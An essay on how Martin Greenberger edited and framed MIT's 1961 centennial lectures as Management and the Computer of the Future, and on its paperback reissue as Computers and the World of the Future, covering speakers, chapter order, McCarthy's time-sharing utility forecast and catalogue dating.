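# Martin Greenberger's framing of Management and the Computer of the Future (1962) and its reissue as Computers and the World of the Future (1964)

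## What were the 1961 lectures, and who was Martin Greenberger?

*Management and the Computer of the Future* (1962) contains eight lectures on computing, given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between March and May 1961, and the discussions that followed them. Martin Greenberger, who taught in MIT's management school, edited the volume, and MIT Press and Wiley published it jointly. MIT Press later reissued the book in paperback as *Computers and the World of the Future*. One library catalogue dates this edition to 1965.

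Library catalogues list both versions at 26 preliminary pages and 340 pages of text, so the paperback was probably much the same book under another name. The first title would have led a bookseller to shelve it with works for managers. The second drops management and widens the subject to the world. An editor frames a book by telling readers what it is about through its title, introduction, order and selection, so a new title can change the framing while the lectures stay the same. Whether the wider title suited the material better depends first on what the lectures were, who gave them and what MIT had asked for.

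### Computing around 1961

People who wanted to use a computer in 1961 generally had to share a very large one and wait their turn. Until 1954, as Greenberger recalled in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), an article for *The Atlantic*, computers were used almost entirely for scientific calculation. In 1954 the General Electric Company in Louisville took delivery of a UNIVAC for business purposes, and computers were soon used for payroll, inventory and customer accounting. Universities were also acquiring more of them. Alan Perlis, who directed the computation centre at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and gave the first of the 1961 lectures, counted more than a hundred computers in American universities, up from fewer than 25 in 1955. Computers and Automation (1961), a trade monthly, printed a version of his talk.

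MIT was unusually well supplied with computing, but its machine was still crowded. In September 1960, MIT (1960) reported in a news release that more than 2,000 students and faculty from 32 New England colleges had learned to use its Computation Center since it opened in June 1957. The release also announced a new $2.5 million IBM 709. According to *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, a commemorative history (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011), the Center already had more work than it could handle by 1958 or 1959. The usual method was batch processing. A user handed in a program on punched cards, the staff ran it in sequence with everybody else's, and the results came back later on paper. A program with a mistake had to be corrected and resubmitted, and most programs needed several rounds. This kept an expensive machine busy but took up more of the programmer's time.

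The proposed remedy was time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, each from a separate terminal. The machine switches between users quickly enough that each seems to have it to himself. John McCarthy, then on the MIT faculty, had urged the idea on the head of the Computation Center in a memorandum of January 1959, and the British researcher Christopher Strachey had presented his own proposal at a UNESCO conference that June. Nobody at MIT had a general system running when the lectures began. Fernando Corbató and two colleagues at the Center, Marjorie Merwin (later Daggett) and Robert Daley, started designing one in the spring of 1961, when the lectures were held. In November they first demonstrated a crude version that served four typewriter terminals. Three years later Greenberger still called such systems experiments. He warned that the overhead of supervising many users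 could multiply the cost of a computation several times, though he expected machines built for the purpose to reduce it.

### A lecture series for MIT's centennial

MIT celebrated its centennial in 1961. The main festivities filled a week in early April and included speeches by the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, as Smith reported in *Macmillan, Rusk Stress Unity In MIT Centennial Addresses* for *The Harvard Crimson*. CBS also made a television series for the centennial, and one programme, *The Thinking Machine*, showed a computer producing the script of a Western. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, appeared in that programme and also took part in the lecture series.

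The School of Industrial Management arranged the lectures under the title "Management and the Computer of the Future". It asked eight speakers to consider "the potentialities and limitations of the computer in activities related to management". A grant from IBM helped pay for the series, but the announcement doesn't give the amount or any conditions. An IBM vice president chaired one session and two of the company's researchers served as discussants, but none of the eight speakers came from IBM.

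IBM already had ties to MIT, however. It had set up the Computation Center with the institute and kept a share of the machine's time. In the early 1960s, according to Walden and Van Vleck, MIT had one eight-hour shift a day, some forty other New England colleges had another, and IBM had the third. The president of IBM raced yachts on Long Island Sound, and when a request came in to calculate the handicaps, the operators were to stop whatever was running to do it. These ties are background to the grant and don't show that IBM steered the lectures.

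Computers and Automation printed the full programme in its April issue, when the first sessions had already taken place.

| Date (1961) | Speaker | Announced title | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Alan J. Perlis, Carnegie Institute of Technology | Computers in the Educational Process | Peter Elias (MIT); J. C. R. Licklider (Bolt, Beranek and Newman) |
| 13 March | Jay W. Forrester, MIT | Managerial Decision Making as a Feedback System | Charles Holt (Carnegie); Ronald A. Howard (MIT) |
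| 22 March | Herbert A. Simon, Carnegie Institute of Technology | Computer Simulation of Human Thinking and Problem Solving | George A. Miller (Harvard); Marvin L. Minsky (MIT) |
| 27 March | John G. Kemeny, Dartmouth College | A Library for 2000 A.D. | Robert M. Fano (MIT); Gilbert W. King (IBM) |
| 5 May | Sir Charles Percy Snow, author and critic | Scientists and Decision Making | Elting E. Morison (MIT); Norbert Wiener (MIT) |
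| 8 May | George W. Brown, University of California, Los Angeles | The Changing Structure of Computer Programs for Describing Complex Processes | Michael P. Barnett (MIT); Grace M. Hopper (Sperry-Rand) |
| 16 May | Nicholas C. Metropolis, University of Chicago | Trends in Computer Design | Gene M. Amdahl (IBM); John McCarthy (MIT) |
| 22 May | John R. Pierce, Bell Telephone Laboratories | What Computers Can Do Better | Walter A. Rosenblith (MIT); Claude E. Shannon (MIT) |

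One speaker in the series cancelled at the last minute, and McCarthy, originally scheduled only as a discussant, gave a lecture on time-sharing, according to *Cybernetics, Time-Sharing, Human-Computer Symbiosis and Online Communities*, a history published in the online journal *First Monday*.

The list is strange for a series on management. Only Forrester's title mentions managers. Of the 24 speakers and discussants, Forrester and Morison belonged to the host School, and Simon and Holt to Carnegie's business school. The rest were mostly mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and physicists. The participants from companies were researchers or engineers, and the one manufacturer on the programme, Robert C. Sprague of the Sprague Electric Company, chaired Forrester's session. On this evidence, "the world" in the 1964 title describes the programme at least as well as "management" in the 1962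 title, a mismatch that existed before the lectures were edited.

The original title can still be defended. Mamo's dissertation on computing and office work, *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011), starts from the premise that the computing culture of the mid-twentieth century was chiefly concerned with problems of administration. In Mamo's account, the research that became artificial intelligence grew out of studies of mental work that aimed to automate the routine decisions of large organisations. If that is right, Simon's lecture on simulating human thought with a computer program was about management, though a reader today would class it as psychology or computer science. By the same reasoning, a library is an administrative problem. The argument is weaker for a talk on trends in computer design.

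Perlis's lecture shows how loosely a speaker could interpret the brief. He argued that every university student should learn to program, engineers and scientists in their first year and liberal arts students by their second. He described a Carnegie course that 46 students had begun the previous term and 200 freshmen were taking that spring. Each student was to work about twenty problems on the computer in a term. That meant some 5,000 programs to mark in sixteen weeks, too many for most instructors to endure, so his staff had programmed the computer to mark them and keep the grades. He discussed management only briefly, in a passage on the "management game", a computer exercise that Carnegie used to teach students about business decisions. He valued the game highly as practice in forecasting, planning and working with other people. But his subject was the university, and the magazine printed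 the talk as "The Role of the Digital Computer in the University".

### Chairmen, discussants and the floor

Each session had a chairman and a lecture, and two invited experts, called discussants, replied to the lecture before the general discussion. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the Second World War, chaired the last session. Philip Morse, who headed the Computation Center and to whom McCarthy had addressed his memorandum on time-sharing, chaired Brown's session.

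Some replies strayed far from the lecture, and further still from management. Licklider, a psychologist who had published an essay the year before on partnership between people and computers, looked forward to a machine that would be part of "real-time thinking" and would help people communicate with one another. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that a computer follows its instructions literally. If its users leave out a restriction, he said, they cannot expect the machine to supply it, and they may not see the danger until it is too late to act. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wanted computer specialists to decide whether they were building machines to compete with human intelligence or to work alongside it. He thought the first aim was a waste of effort at that stage. *Cybernetics, Time-Sharing, Human-Computer Symbiosis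 and Online Communities* quotes all three from the 1962 volume. Bar-Hillel is not listed in the announced programme, so he was probably speaking from the audience.

Such remarks survive because MIT had undertaken from the start to publish the whole series, including the discussion. *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a blog post, describes the book as a transcript of recordings that included the audience's questions. (The post also calls McCarthy's lecture the first public mention of time-sharing, which is wrong because Strachey had discussed it in a 1959 talk.) Any judgement of Greenberger as editor should take MIT's undertaking into account, because it meant he could not shape the book by leaving things out. He could shape it only through the title, the introduction, the order and whatever tidying the transcript needed.

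### Martin Greenberger

Greenberger, born in 1931 according to library catalogues, was about thirty when the lectures took place. He had joined the MIT faculty in 1958. In May 1964, *The Atlantic* described him as an associate professor at the School of Industrial Management who had been working with computers for fourteen years. He would therefore have started in about 1950, several years before businesses first installed computers.

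Greenberger may have proposed the lecture series as well as edited it. *Cybernetics, Time-Sharing, Human-Computer Symbiosis and Online Communities* quotes him telling interviewers in October 1988, "I proposed a series of lectures on the computer and the future." He recalled that MIT had asked for ways to mark its centennial, and that he and his colleagues then gathered the best people they could find, whatever their fields. The April 1961 announcement credits the School and does not mention him, so the claim rests on his memory 27 years after the event. It is plausible, though, because Fano and Licklider, both discussants in 1961, took part in the same round of interviews, and the School later gave him the book to edit.

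Greenberger remembered proposing lectures on "the computer and the future", with no mention of management. Perhaps that was the original idea, and "management" was added because a management school was funding the lectures and sending the invitations. It is just as possible that by 1988 the paperback's title, or two decades of wider interests, had influenced his memory.

After 1961, Greenberger's research turned to time-shared computing, the subject of McCarthy's lecture. He was at Project MAC, MIT's large programme in the field, from its first summer. Fano had written the proposal for the project, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, where Licklider had gone in 1962, funded it under a contract signed in June 1963. An early progress report, *The MAC System*, credits McCarthy's 1961 lecture with making the case for a computer that many people could use at once. Greenberger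 later said he admired the openness of Corbató's system, which challenged users from any discipline to design a subsystem of their own.

Greenberger took up the challenge himself, and with his students built commands for simulating the stock market, accounting, production scheduling and similar operations. They combined these into a system called OPS (On-line Programming and Simulation). *The Two Sides of Time Sharing* (Greenberger, 1965), a paper based on material for an international computing congress, lists his affiliations as Project MAC and the Sloan School of Management, formerly the School of Industrial Management. By then he had also described in *The Atlantic* an "information utility" that would sell computing to subscribers much as a power company sells electricity.

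In *The OPS-1 Manual*, Greenberger wrote that Project MAC and other efforts were adapting the new computers to a wide range of human activity, and that OPS-1, the first version of the system, was the trial system for "activities relating to management". MIT had used almost the same phrase in its brief to the 1961 speakers, but there it described the subject of the whole series rather than one field among many.

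## How did Greenberger introduce and arrange the lectures?

MIT had promised to print the whole series, so Greenberger's judgement shows mainly in how he arranged the lectures. His introduction would be better evidence, but the university copies of the volume online can be searched but not read. Part of the arrangement can be worked out from Mamo, who cites three of the chapters with their page numbers.

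### The order of the chapters

Greenberger did not print the lectures in the order they were given. Perlis opened the series on 9 March, but his lecture begins on page 180 of the 340-page book. McCarthy's comes next and then Brown's, although the programme put Brown's session eight days before the one McCarthy took over.

| Speaker | Place in the series | Announced title | Title in the 1962 volume | Pages |
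|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis | First | Computers in the Educational Process | The Computer in the University | 180–217 |
| McCarthy, in place of Metropolis | Seventh | Trends in Computer Design (Metropolis) | Time-Sharing Computer Systems | 220–248 |
| Brown | Sixth | The Changing Structure of Computer Programs for Describing Complex Processes | A New Concept in Programming | 250–287 |

The page numbers also indicate roughly where the other five lectures appear. Brown's chapter ends on page 287, and the bibliography starts on page 327 in the paperback, which has the same number of pages as the hardback. That leaves room for one more chapter of about the usual length, so the other four must fill the 179 pages before Perlis. The last chapter is probably Pierce's, since he was due to close the lecture series. In that case the first four are by Snow, Forrester, Simon and Kemeny, in some order.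 Snow's lecture, the fifth on the programme, probably opens the book, though from the page numbers alone it could come anywhere before Perlis's or at the end.

If Snow does come first, and the others kept the order in which they spoke, the book has a thematic order that the lecture series lacked. It begins with decisions: Snow on scientists' part in them, Forrester on how managers make them, and Simon on whether a program can imitate the thinking behind them. It then moves to the library and the university, then to the machine and its programs, and ends with Pierce on the general question of what computers are good for. The lecture series had started with the university, gone on to the firm and the human mind, and reached Snow only after a break of more than five weeks.

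This order suits the title *Management and the Computer of the Future*. Only one of the announced titles had mentioned managers, and Greenberger seems to have moved the lectures closest to managers' work to the front. Snow may have come first simply because he was a famous novelist whom any publisher would have wanted on the first page, but fame doesn't explain why Perlis moved from first place to fifth.

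Keeping Perlis's lecture first would have been an odd way to start a book on management. In the version that Computers and Automation printed, he began by counting the computers in American universities and gave much of the credit to "intelligent planning by International Business Machines Corp." and to some stubborn officials at the National Science Foundation. The book would thus have opened with praise for the series' sponsor. There is no evidence that this troubled Greenberger, but readers who had bought the book for advice on running a firm would have had to wait for it.

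Putting McCarthy straight after Perlis in the book also makes sense, because McCarthy proposed a solution to a problem Perlis raised. Their lectures were more than two months apart. Perlis complained that numerical analysis courses gave students too little contact with the computer, partly because machine time was "just not available". By Mamo's account, users of MIT's Computation Center often waited 24 to 36 hours for their results, which made the computer impractical for teaching undergraduates. McCarthy had estimated in his 1959 memorandum that time-sharing could cut the wait to as little as one second.

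### Shorter titles

The new chapter titles are plainer than the announced ones, but Greenberger may not have written them. Perlis's lecture had three titles in little more than a year. The one that Computers and Automation printed within weeks of the lecture is much closer to the book's title than to MIT's, so Perlis himself is the most likely source of the change.

Brown's title changed more, from "Describing Complex Processes" to "A New Concept in Programming." A manager could at least tell from the first title what the programs might be for, since a factory or a market is a complex process. The second is easier to read and emphasizes novelty, but it leaves out the purpose. If Greenberger chose it, he wasn't trying to make every lecture look like a lecture on management.

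### McCarthy's lecture and its ending

The largest change to the contents happened because a speaker cancelled and McCarthy took his place. The speaker was evidently Metropolis, since Amdahl, who was due to reply to him, replies in McCarthy's chapter instead.

McCarthy was already arguing for time-sharing within MIT, which had set up a Long-Range Computation Study Group in 1960 to plan its future computing. Mamo reports that Herbert Teager, who chaired the group's working party, wrote a massive report that every other member opposed. McCarthy took a leading part in writing an alternative, dated April 1961, which everyone signed except Teager and Wesley Clark, a computer designer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It recommended that MIT introduce a form of time-sharing at once and work with manufacturers on a suitable machine. It also drew on Bush's 1945 idea of a desk-sized memory machine and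 Licklider's essay about partnership between people and computers. Bush and Licklider both took part in the lectures.

The session on computer design took place the following month. The speaker argued for one way of using computers rather than surveying the field, during a dispute about what MIT should buy. The resulting chapter was more pointed than the programme would have led readers to expect, though Greenberger is unlikely to have planned this.

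Greenberger may have had more influence on the ending of McCarthy's lecture. He told Mamo in an April 2009 interview that he had urged McCarthy to add the closing forecast that "computation may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Companies would sell computing over telephone lines. Each subscriber would pay only for the capacity he used, yet would have access to every programming language that a very large system offered. McCarthy thought this could become the basis of an important new industry.

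Mamo also writes that the book took its title from this passage. That can't be right, because Computers and Automation had printed "Management and the Computer of the Future" as the series title in April, before McCarthy spoke. McCarthy was probably fitting his conclusion to the title he had been given.

Greenberger's claim calls for some caution, because he made it 48 years after the event and had a stake in it, having published his own essay on computing as a utility in 1964. The comparison was also circulating at MIT before the lecture. The alternative report likened managing the Computation Center's processing power to balancing the load on an electricity grid. That was an engineer's comparison, about spreading demand evenly over a scarce machine, whereas the lecture's ending is about companies, subscribers and bills, which a teacher in a management school might have asked for. Greenberger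 may well have persuaded McCarthy to describe the computing utility as a business, even if he didn't give him the analogy.

Even the modest version would mean that Greenberger influenced what at least one speaker said, as well as where the lecture went in the book. It would also mean that the book's best-known forecast was partly an answer to its title.

The School had its own reasons for treating computers as a management subject. In 1955 Morse and Eli Shapiro, whom Mamo identifies as the School's dean, had argued that the School should become the centre of computing at MIT because it studied both the technology of automation and its effects on society. The plan failed, partly through inertia among the scientists and partly because some of the School's own teachers showed little interest. Six years later the School hosted the institute's computer specialists for a few evenings, in a lecture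 series with "management" in its title.

### What the discussions added

MIT printed the replies along with the lectures, so no speaker had the last word. Discussion takes up at least eleven of the 29 pages in McCarthy's chapter. McCarthy forecasts a computing utility on page 236, and by page 238 Amdahl is doubting whether every user would want to operate his own console: "Not everyone wishes to operate his own typewriter."

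Amdahl worked for IBM, where his doubt was widespread. When IBM learned that MIT meant to build a time-sharing system, it questioned the demand and encouraged MIT to find out whether the faculty wanted one. Members of the study group thought IBM was stalling, and McCarthy left for Stanford in frustration. MIT later chose General Electric as its partner for a larger system, and in 1966 IBM hurriedly added time-sharing to one of its new machines. A reader of the 1962 volume could have foreseen this quarrel from a single exchange, but not from McCarthy's lecture alone, which expressed only confidence.

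The discussion brought management into Brown's chapter. Hopper, who had led work on programming languages close to ordinary English, said that programmers had invented symbols that left managers ignorant of what was going on. She told of an Air Force colonel who was delighted that programs could now be in English because his side could "take back command of the Air Force from those damned programmers". But she had found that programmers couldn't write in English even when the system allowed it, so she gave the coding to teams of women typists. She said the typists knew that they were "the ones who are really programming the computer".

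Hopper's stories raise a practical question for any manager: who controls an organisation when only a few of its staff can read the instructions its machines follow? A reader would not expect this question from Brown's title, old or new. The discussions thus gave the book some of the management content that the lecture titles lacked, without Greenberger having to commission it.

Greenberger seems to have edited the talk lightly. Perlis's chapter still includes Licklider's mildly indecent joke about a sign on a friend's wall. The same openness limited what any introduction could do, since an editor can't make a linguist in the audience or an engineer from IBM keep to the theme he gives the book.

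### Snow's evening

Snow was the only speaker listed without a post at a university or laboratory, but his session had close ties to the School. Howard W. Johnson, the School's dean, chaired only this lecture, and Morison, one of its two discussants, taught at the School. If Snow's lecture does open the book, Greenberger began with the session that most involved his own School.

A few months earlier, in the Harvard lectures published as *Science and Government*, Snow had argued that in advanced industrial countries a handful of men make the most important choices in secret. He said that those legally responsible for these choices cannot judge the science themselves and must rely on advisers. His MIT title, "Scientists and Decision Making", pointed to the same problem. A computer makes the problem worse if a minister or company director must also take its results on trust.

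Snow's discussants were well chosen for the subject. Morison, a historian, had recently published a life of Henry Stimson, who was secretary of war when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. The decision to drop them fits Snow's description better than most. Wiener was due to speak at this session, so his warning about machines that follow their instructions literally very probably belongs to it.

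Snow and Wiener worried about different things. Snow's problem lay with people, and less secrecy and more people in government who understood science would go some way toward remedying it. Wiener's would remain even if every official were a trained scientist and every meeting were public, because the people giving the instructions might still not foresee the consequences. Corbató, at MIT's own Computation Center, had lent support to Wiener's view in 1957, when he told the National Science Foundation that a machine of the IBM 704's size was so complex that its designers "literally are not aware of all of its capabilities". Corbató was asking for money and offered this as a reason for research. Wiener feared that people would rely on such machines before the research was done.

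Forrester and Simon were more comfortable with handing decisions to rules. In *Industrial Dynamics*, published in the same year as the lectures, Forrester recalled that the armed forces had taken only ten years to accept automatic decisions in air defence, which had meant turning officers' "tactical judgment and experience" into formal procedures. He saw a lesson in this for industry. Simon, as Mamo describes his views in the early 1960s, thought that computers could take over many of middle managers' routine decisions, where the goals are well defined and the possible actions are limited. He left less structured problems to people at the top, aided by computers.

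The order of the chapters affects the argument. Forrester and Simon were due to speak in March and Snow in May, so in the lecture hall Snow's doubts came as a late reply to them. If his lecture opens the book, a reader starts with the question of who ought to decide and reads Forrester's and Simon's proposals with it in mind. This doesn't prove that Greenberger shared Snow's worry, since an editor can also put a famous sceptic first to let the engineers answer him over the next three hundred pages.

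Evidence from ordinary offices supports part of what Snow feared, though on a much smaller scale than war and peace. Ida Hoos, who studied office automation, reported in 1960 that data-processing staff were gaining independence because managers could not follow their work. At the end of the 1960s, the management theorist Thomas Whisler observed authority moving from established departments to the specialists who built and ran the computer systems. Mamo, who describes both studies, adds Whisler's point that the hierarchy remained, but much of it was now inside the programs, where it was harder to see.

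## What did the new title of 1964 change?

Greenberger had apparently arranged the lectures to suit a book about management. When MIT Press reissued the book in paperback in 1964, the arrangement probably stayed the same, but the new title omitted the word "management".

### Dating the paperback

The 1962 hardback, from MIT Press and Wiley, cost $6. Open Library's record of the paperback, taken from an Oregon library catalogue, lists it as the first MIT Press paperback edition and dates it 1964. CAVAL, an Australian library consortium, has a copy under the new title dated "[1965, c1962]". By convention, the square brackets mean that the cataloguer supplied the date, and the "c" stands for copyright. This copy is probably from a second printing in 1965 that kept the 1962 copyright notice.

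That notice is the most likely reason some catalogues date the paperback two years too early. Copyright in a text normally runs from its first publication, so a reissue carries the old year, and a cataloguer who has no other date may use it. The University of the Philippines lists one copy of Greenberger's retitled book as "[c1962]" and another as "c1965". Japan's union catalogue gives 1962, without the "c", for the paperback, but adds that the hardcover had the earlier title.

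The Computer History Museum in California also dates its copy of Greenberger's paperback to 1962, and lists both Wiley and MIT Press as publishers. The record includes a Library of Congress number, 62-13234, whose first two digits stand for 1962. The cataloguer probably copied some details from the hardback's record.

Some more exact dates are doubtful. The bookseller Blackwell's dates Greenberger's paperback to 15 March 1964, and Open Library lists a hardcover, already under the new title, for 15 March 1962. The repeated day and month look like a placeholder in a database, and 15 March 1964 was a Sunday. The supposed 1962 hardcover also has an ISBN, but publishers adopted ISBNs only several years later.

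The physical descriptions are more consistent. The catalogues list both versions as 21 centimetres tall, with page counts of 26 and 340. Blackwell's gives 368 pages, two more than the catalogues' total, perhaps because of blanks at the end. MIT Press most likely printed the paperback from the 1962 pages and put a new cover on them, since resetting the type would be unlikely to have produced exactly the same length.

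However, matching page counts don't prove that the wording stayed the same. Greenberger could have rewritten a paragraph of his introduction without adding a page, and the introduction is where a reader would look for an explanation of the new title.

The catalogues contain one small sign of a change near the front of the book. CAVAL's record of Greenberger's hardback describes the lectures as "part of the centennial year" of MIT. The 1964 record has "part of the celebration of M. I. T.'s centennial year", in quotation marks, which usually means the cataloguer copied the words from the book. Someone may have reworded the sentence for the paperback, but the Japanese and Californian records of the paperback have the hardback's wording, so the difference may come only from what each cataloguer copied.

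### From "management" to "the world"

The new title changed what "of the future" describes from the computer to the world. *Management and the Computer of the Future* suggests a forecast about a new machine that management will have to deal with. In *Computers and the World of the Future*, computers are already familiar, and the title suggests a forecast about life with them in a new world.

The new title also changed "the computer" to "computers". The singular was a common way to refer to a type of machine, as in "the automobile", and MIT had used it in its brief to the speakers. The plural suggests many machines at work, which was a fair description by May 1964, when *The Atlantic* noted in introducing Greenberger's essay that industries had successfully applied thousands of them. But the singular better suited McCarthy's forecast of many subscribers sharing one very large system. The plural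 may simply have sounded better at the start of a title.

MIT needed the original title before anyone had given a lecture. Whoever chose the 1964 title already had the book and could fit the title to what the speakers had said.

Librarians took little notice of the new title and classified the book with works on business and office management. CAVAL lists the 1965 printing under "Industrial management" and "Electronic data processing", with a Library of Congress shelf number for data processing in business and a Dewey number for office work. The Computer History Museum's record has the subject heading "Business -- Data processing" and a shelf number for management.

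The book also still mentioned management near the front. The 1964 record quotes a statement that the School of Industrial Management had sponsored the lectures. The School changed its name that same year to the Alfred P. Sloan School of Management, keeping the word "management" that the book's title had dropped.

### Did the lectures already cover "the world"?

The new title can be read as a bigger claim for the same book, or as a correction of a title that had been too narrow from the start. The subjects on the programme support the second reading, since libraries, universities, human thinking and government decisions fit the new title better than the old one.

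Computers were already in use well outside business when the lectures began, so their spread between 1961 and 1964 may not explain why the title changed. The issue of Computers and Automation that printed the lecture programme also reported on a computer system for Connecticut's 1.2 million motor registrations, which the police could search for the car in a hit-and-run. Other reports in the issue covered a Defense Department catalogue of three and a half million supply items and an $88,283 federal grant for research on a computer that would choose lessons for high school students.

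The same issue announced the theme of a computer conference planned for December 1961, "Computers -- Key to Total Systems Control". Bruce Oldfield, the programme chairman, said that people had until recently treated computers as ends in themselves, but now treated them as one part of larger systems in "government, defense, industry, and business management". MIT could therefore have used the wider title in 1961, since computers were already being described as having uses beyond management.

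The case for a correction is weaker on how computers would affect people's lives. Many people in 1961 worried most about work. In the magazine's letters pages, Victor Paschkis, an engineer at Columbia University, replied to an article by the automation consultant John Diebold. Paschkis thought that nearly all of Diebold's reasons for automating came down to saving labour, so permanent mass unemployment could be avoided only by producing more or working less. Producing more would be acceptable in the long run, he wrote, only if the wealth was shared with poorer parts of the world. Working less would require an education that encouraged creativity, because "Western man today hardly knows what to do with his leisure time."

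Diebold agreed about leisure and about sharing the gains with poorer countries, but he disagreed about the cause of unemployment, which he blamed on an economy that was growing too slowly. He thought automation was mainly valuable for making better use of capital, including hospitals and schools. Both men were discussing what computers and automatic machinery would do to the world. None of the eight announced lecture titles mentions jobs, wages, leisure or poor countries. MIT had not asked anyone to lecture on these subjects, though the speakers and discussants may have raised them.

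The programme also had little of the geographical breadth that "World" in the new title might suggest. Of the 24 speakers and discussants it listed, eleven worked at MIT, and Snow was the only one from outside the United States.

The new title therefore described the lectures' subjects better, but it could also lead readers to expect a book about what would happen to ordinary workers, which the old title did not. Someone who bought the paperback for that reason had more cause to feel misled than a manager who might have thought the hardback's chapter on libraries was off topic. "Computers and the Work of Experts" would have described the programme more accurately than either title.

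The publisher's synopsis of Greenberger's paperback, as printed by Blackwell's, goes further than the title. It lists management as one of four fields in which the computer is used ("medicine and economics, management and physics"), although no lecture title refers to medicine or physics. The last sentence of the synopsis returns to the original theme, however, with the "profound changes" that computers had made in how people make decisions.

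The synopsis also relies on famous names. It opens with Bush and Simon, although the programme listed Bush only as chairman of the final session. Snow heads the list of contributors, and Forrester, the only lecturer whose lecture title mentions managers, comes twelfth. McCarthy is not named and is included only among the "others". The synopsis is undated, so it may not be how MIT Press sold the book in 1964. It describes "the first twenty years" of the computer, which would fit the mid-1960s, but a later copywriter could have counted back from the paperback's date.

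### Reviews of the hardback

At least four journals reviewed the book under its first title, and only one of them was for managers. Charles Golden reviewed it in January 1963 for the journal of the Industrial Research Institute, whose readers ran company laboratories. Charles Killingsworth, a Michigan State University economist who studied automation and employment, reviewed it that year for *The Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*.

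The other two journals were mathematical. *The American Mathematical Monthly* reviewed Greenberger's volume in March 1963. The University of Tennessee keeps that review among the works of Harlan Mills, who later became well known for his methods of writing reliable software. J. Lambek, a mathematician at McGill University, wrote a notice of the volume for the *Canadian Mathematical Bulletin*.

Lambek began by explaining that the evening lectures had the same title as the book, and he noted without complaint that the speakers and discussants "came from many different fields". This shows that a reader with no connection to the School noticed the mixture at once. It is unclear whether any of the four reviewers thought the title too narrow.

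The range of journals that reviewed the book is some evidence that the word "management" did not put off mathematicians and social scientists, as MIT Press may have feared. But editors usually receive review copies from the publisher, while bookshop customers have to pick the book up themselves, so the original title could still have reduced sales.

Three of the reviews appeared in 1963, so MIT Press could have read them before it chose a new title. Lambek's review in the *Bulletin* is dated 1964, so it introduced readers to the book as *Management and the Computer of the Future* in the same year that the paperback came out under the new title.

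### Who chose the new title?

The available records don't show who chose the new title or why. Greenberger is an obvious candidate. He was writing about computers for the general public that spring, and he later remembered having proposed lectures on "the computer and the future". As editor, he would normally have had at least a chance to object to the title, but none of this shows that it was his idea.

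MIT Press had a commercial reason to want a new title. It had parted from Wiley in 1962, after a long partnership, and is the only publisher in the 1964 record. It could sell the same lectures in paperback to students and general readers, who were less likely than managers to pay $6 for a hardback. "The world" would interest more of them than "management". This explanation doesn't require Greenberger to have changed his mind about what the lectures meant, and it fits the page counts, since a new cover costs much less than a revised book.

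The new title could have been both a sales decision and an honest correction, if someone at the Press wanted wider appeal and found that the contents already justified most of the new wording. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Greenberger came to see the lectures differently between 1962 and 1964 and renamed them for that reason. A revised introduction would be good evidence for that claim, but nothing in the catalogues suggests there was one.

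### Which title later writers use

Both titles remain in use. Mamo's dissertation and the history in *First Monday* draw on the 1962 volume. The new title appears in later reading lists, sometimes with the date 1962, as it does in the Japanese and Californian catalogues.

Citing the book as "*Computers and the World of the Future*, 1962" is a more serious mistake than most bibliographic errors, because it implies that Greenberger and MIT presented the lectures from the beginning as a book about society at large. The 1962 title still referred to management, so a historian who relied on the later title would date the wider framing two years too early. Quotations from McCarthy or Perlis can be cited under either title, since the chapters appear to be the same in both versions.

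## What did Greenberger himself expect computers to do to society?

Greenberger made his own case in an *Atlantic* essay of May 1964, the year the paperback appeared. He expected computing to spread into homes, offices, classrooms and factories. He thought that by 2000, "barring unforeseen obstacles", people might find a commercial computer service as ordinary as the telephone.

### Computing as a kind of electricity

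Greenberger began by comparing computation to electric power. Both are general services with many uses. Electricity gives light, heat and motion, while computation can balance accounts, search text, control instruments or simulate a process. The comparison would have failed in 1954 because computers made too many errors, but by 1964 better components had largely solved that problem.

Computing had not spread through industry as electricity had because it was hard to sell in small amounts. The basic price was not the obstacle. Three cents paid for about thirty thousand additions, excluding overhead, communication and programming, or kept a large bulb lit all night. Computation was also getting cheaper, while electric rates had stayed flat for over twenty years. But a power company can easily supply a single watt-hour, whereas time-sharing added a heavy overhead and kept people with long jobs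 waiting when demand was high. Greenberger attributed much of this delay to users not being charged, and he expected prices to reduce it.

He admitted three further differences between computing and electricity. Computers seemed "complex, forbidding" and distant to most people, whereas anyone can flip a switch. An electrical appliance has its function built in, but a computer does nearly all the work itself, and its terminals do little more than pass information in and out. He expected more specialised terminals to appear, and pointed out that most appliances had come after the power lines. Finally, electricity flows one way, while a computer user steers the work by responding to what comes back.

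Greenberger thought these differences made it uncertain how a computing utility would develop. Two-way use also means that a computing company handling a household's purchases, wages and investments has a record of what its members did, while a power company's meter records only how much electricity they used. Greenberger never connected this consequence to the electricity comparison.

### Who should own the information utility?

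Others shared Greenberger's idea of computing as a utility. McCarthy had forecast such a utility in his 1961 lecture, and Time magazine, reporting on Project MAC, expected computers to become "a sort of public utility of information". Greenberger went further into the economics, asking whether there would be one national company, like American Telephone and Telegraph, or many local ones, like the Boston Gas Company, and whether government should regulate them.

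Greenberger's case for regulation starts with the fact that computation can't be stored, so a utility must own enough equipment to meet peak demand, and much of that equipment stands idle at other times. Electricity producers had the same problem, and it was one reason they were public utilities. The other reason was that competitors would wastefully duplicate their network of lines. This second reason seemed not to apply to an information utility, because it could use existing communication lines.

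But Greenberger thought the programs, if not the lines, might "tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly". The utility would need an enormous programming system to supervise its operations, and that system might be useless on any other machine. If several companies each wrote one, most of the effort would be wasted. On the other hand, he thought competition encouraged the "imagination and hard work" needed to build the utility. He left the choice open, but predicted that even a private industry would probably end up with one or two giant firms in control.

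Both sides of this argument concern only cost or innovation. Greenberger did not mention that regulation might also protect subscribers from a company that held their financial records. Subscribers would have had good reason to want that protection if the company had no serious rival.

### Insurance for the less risky half

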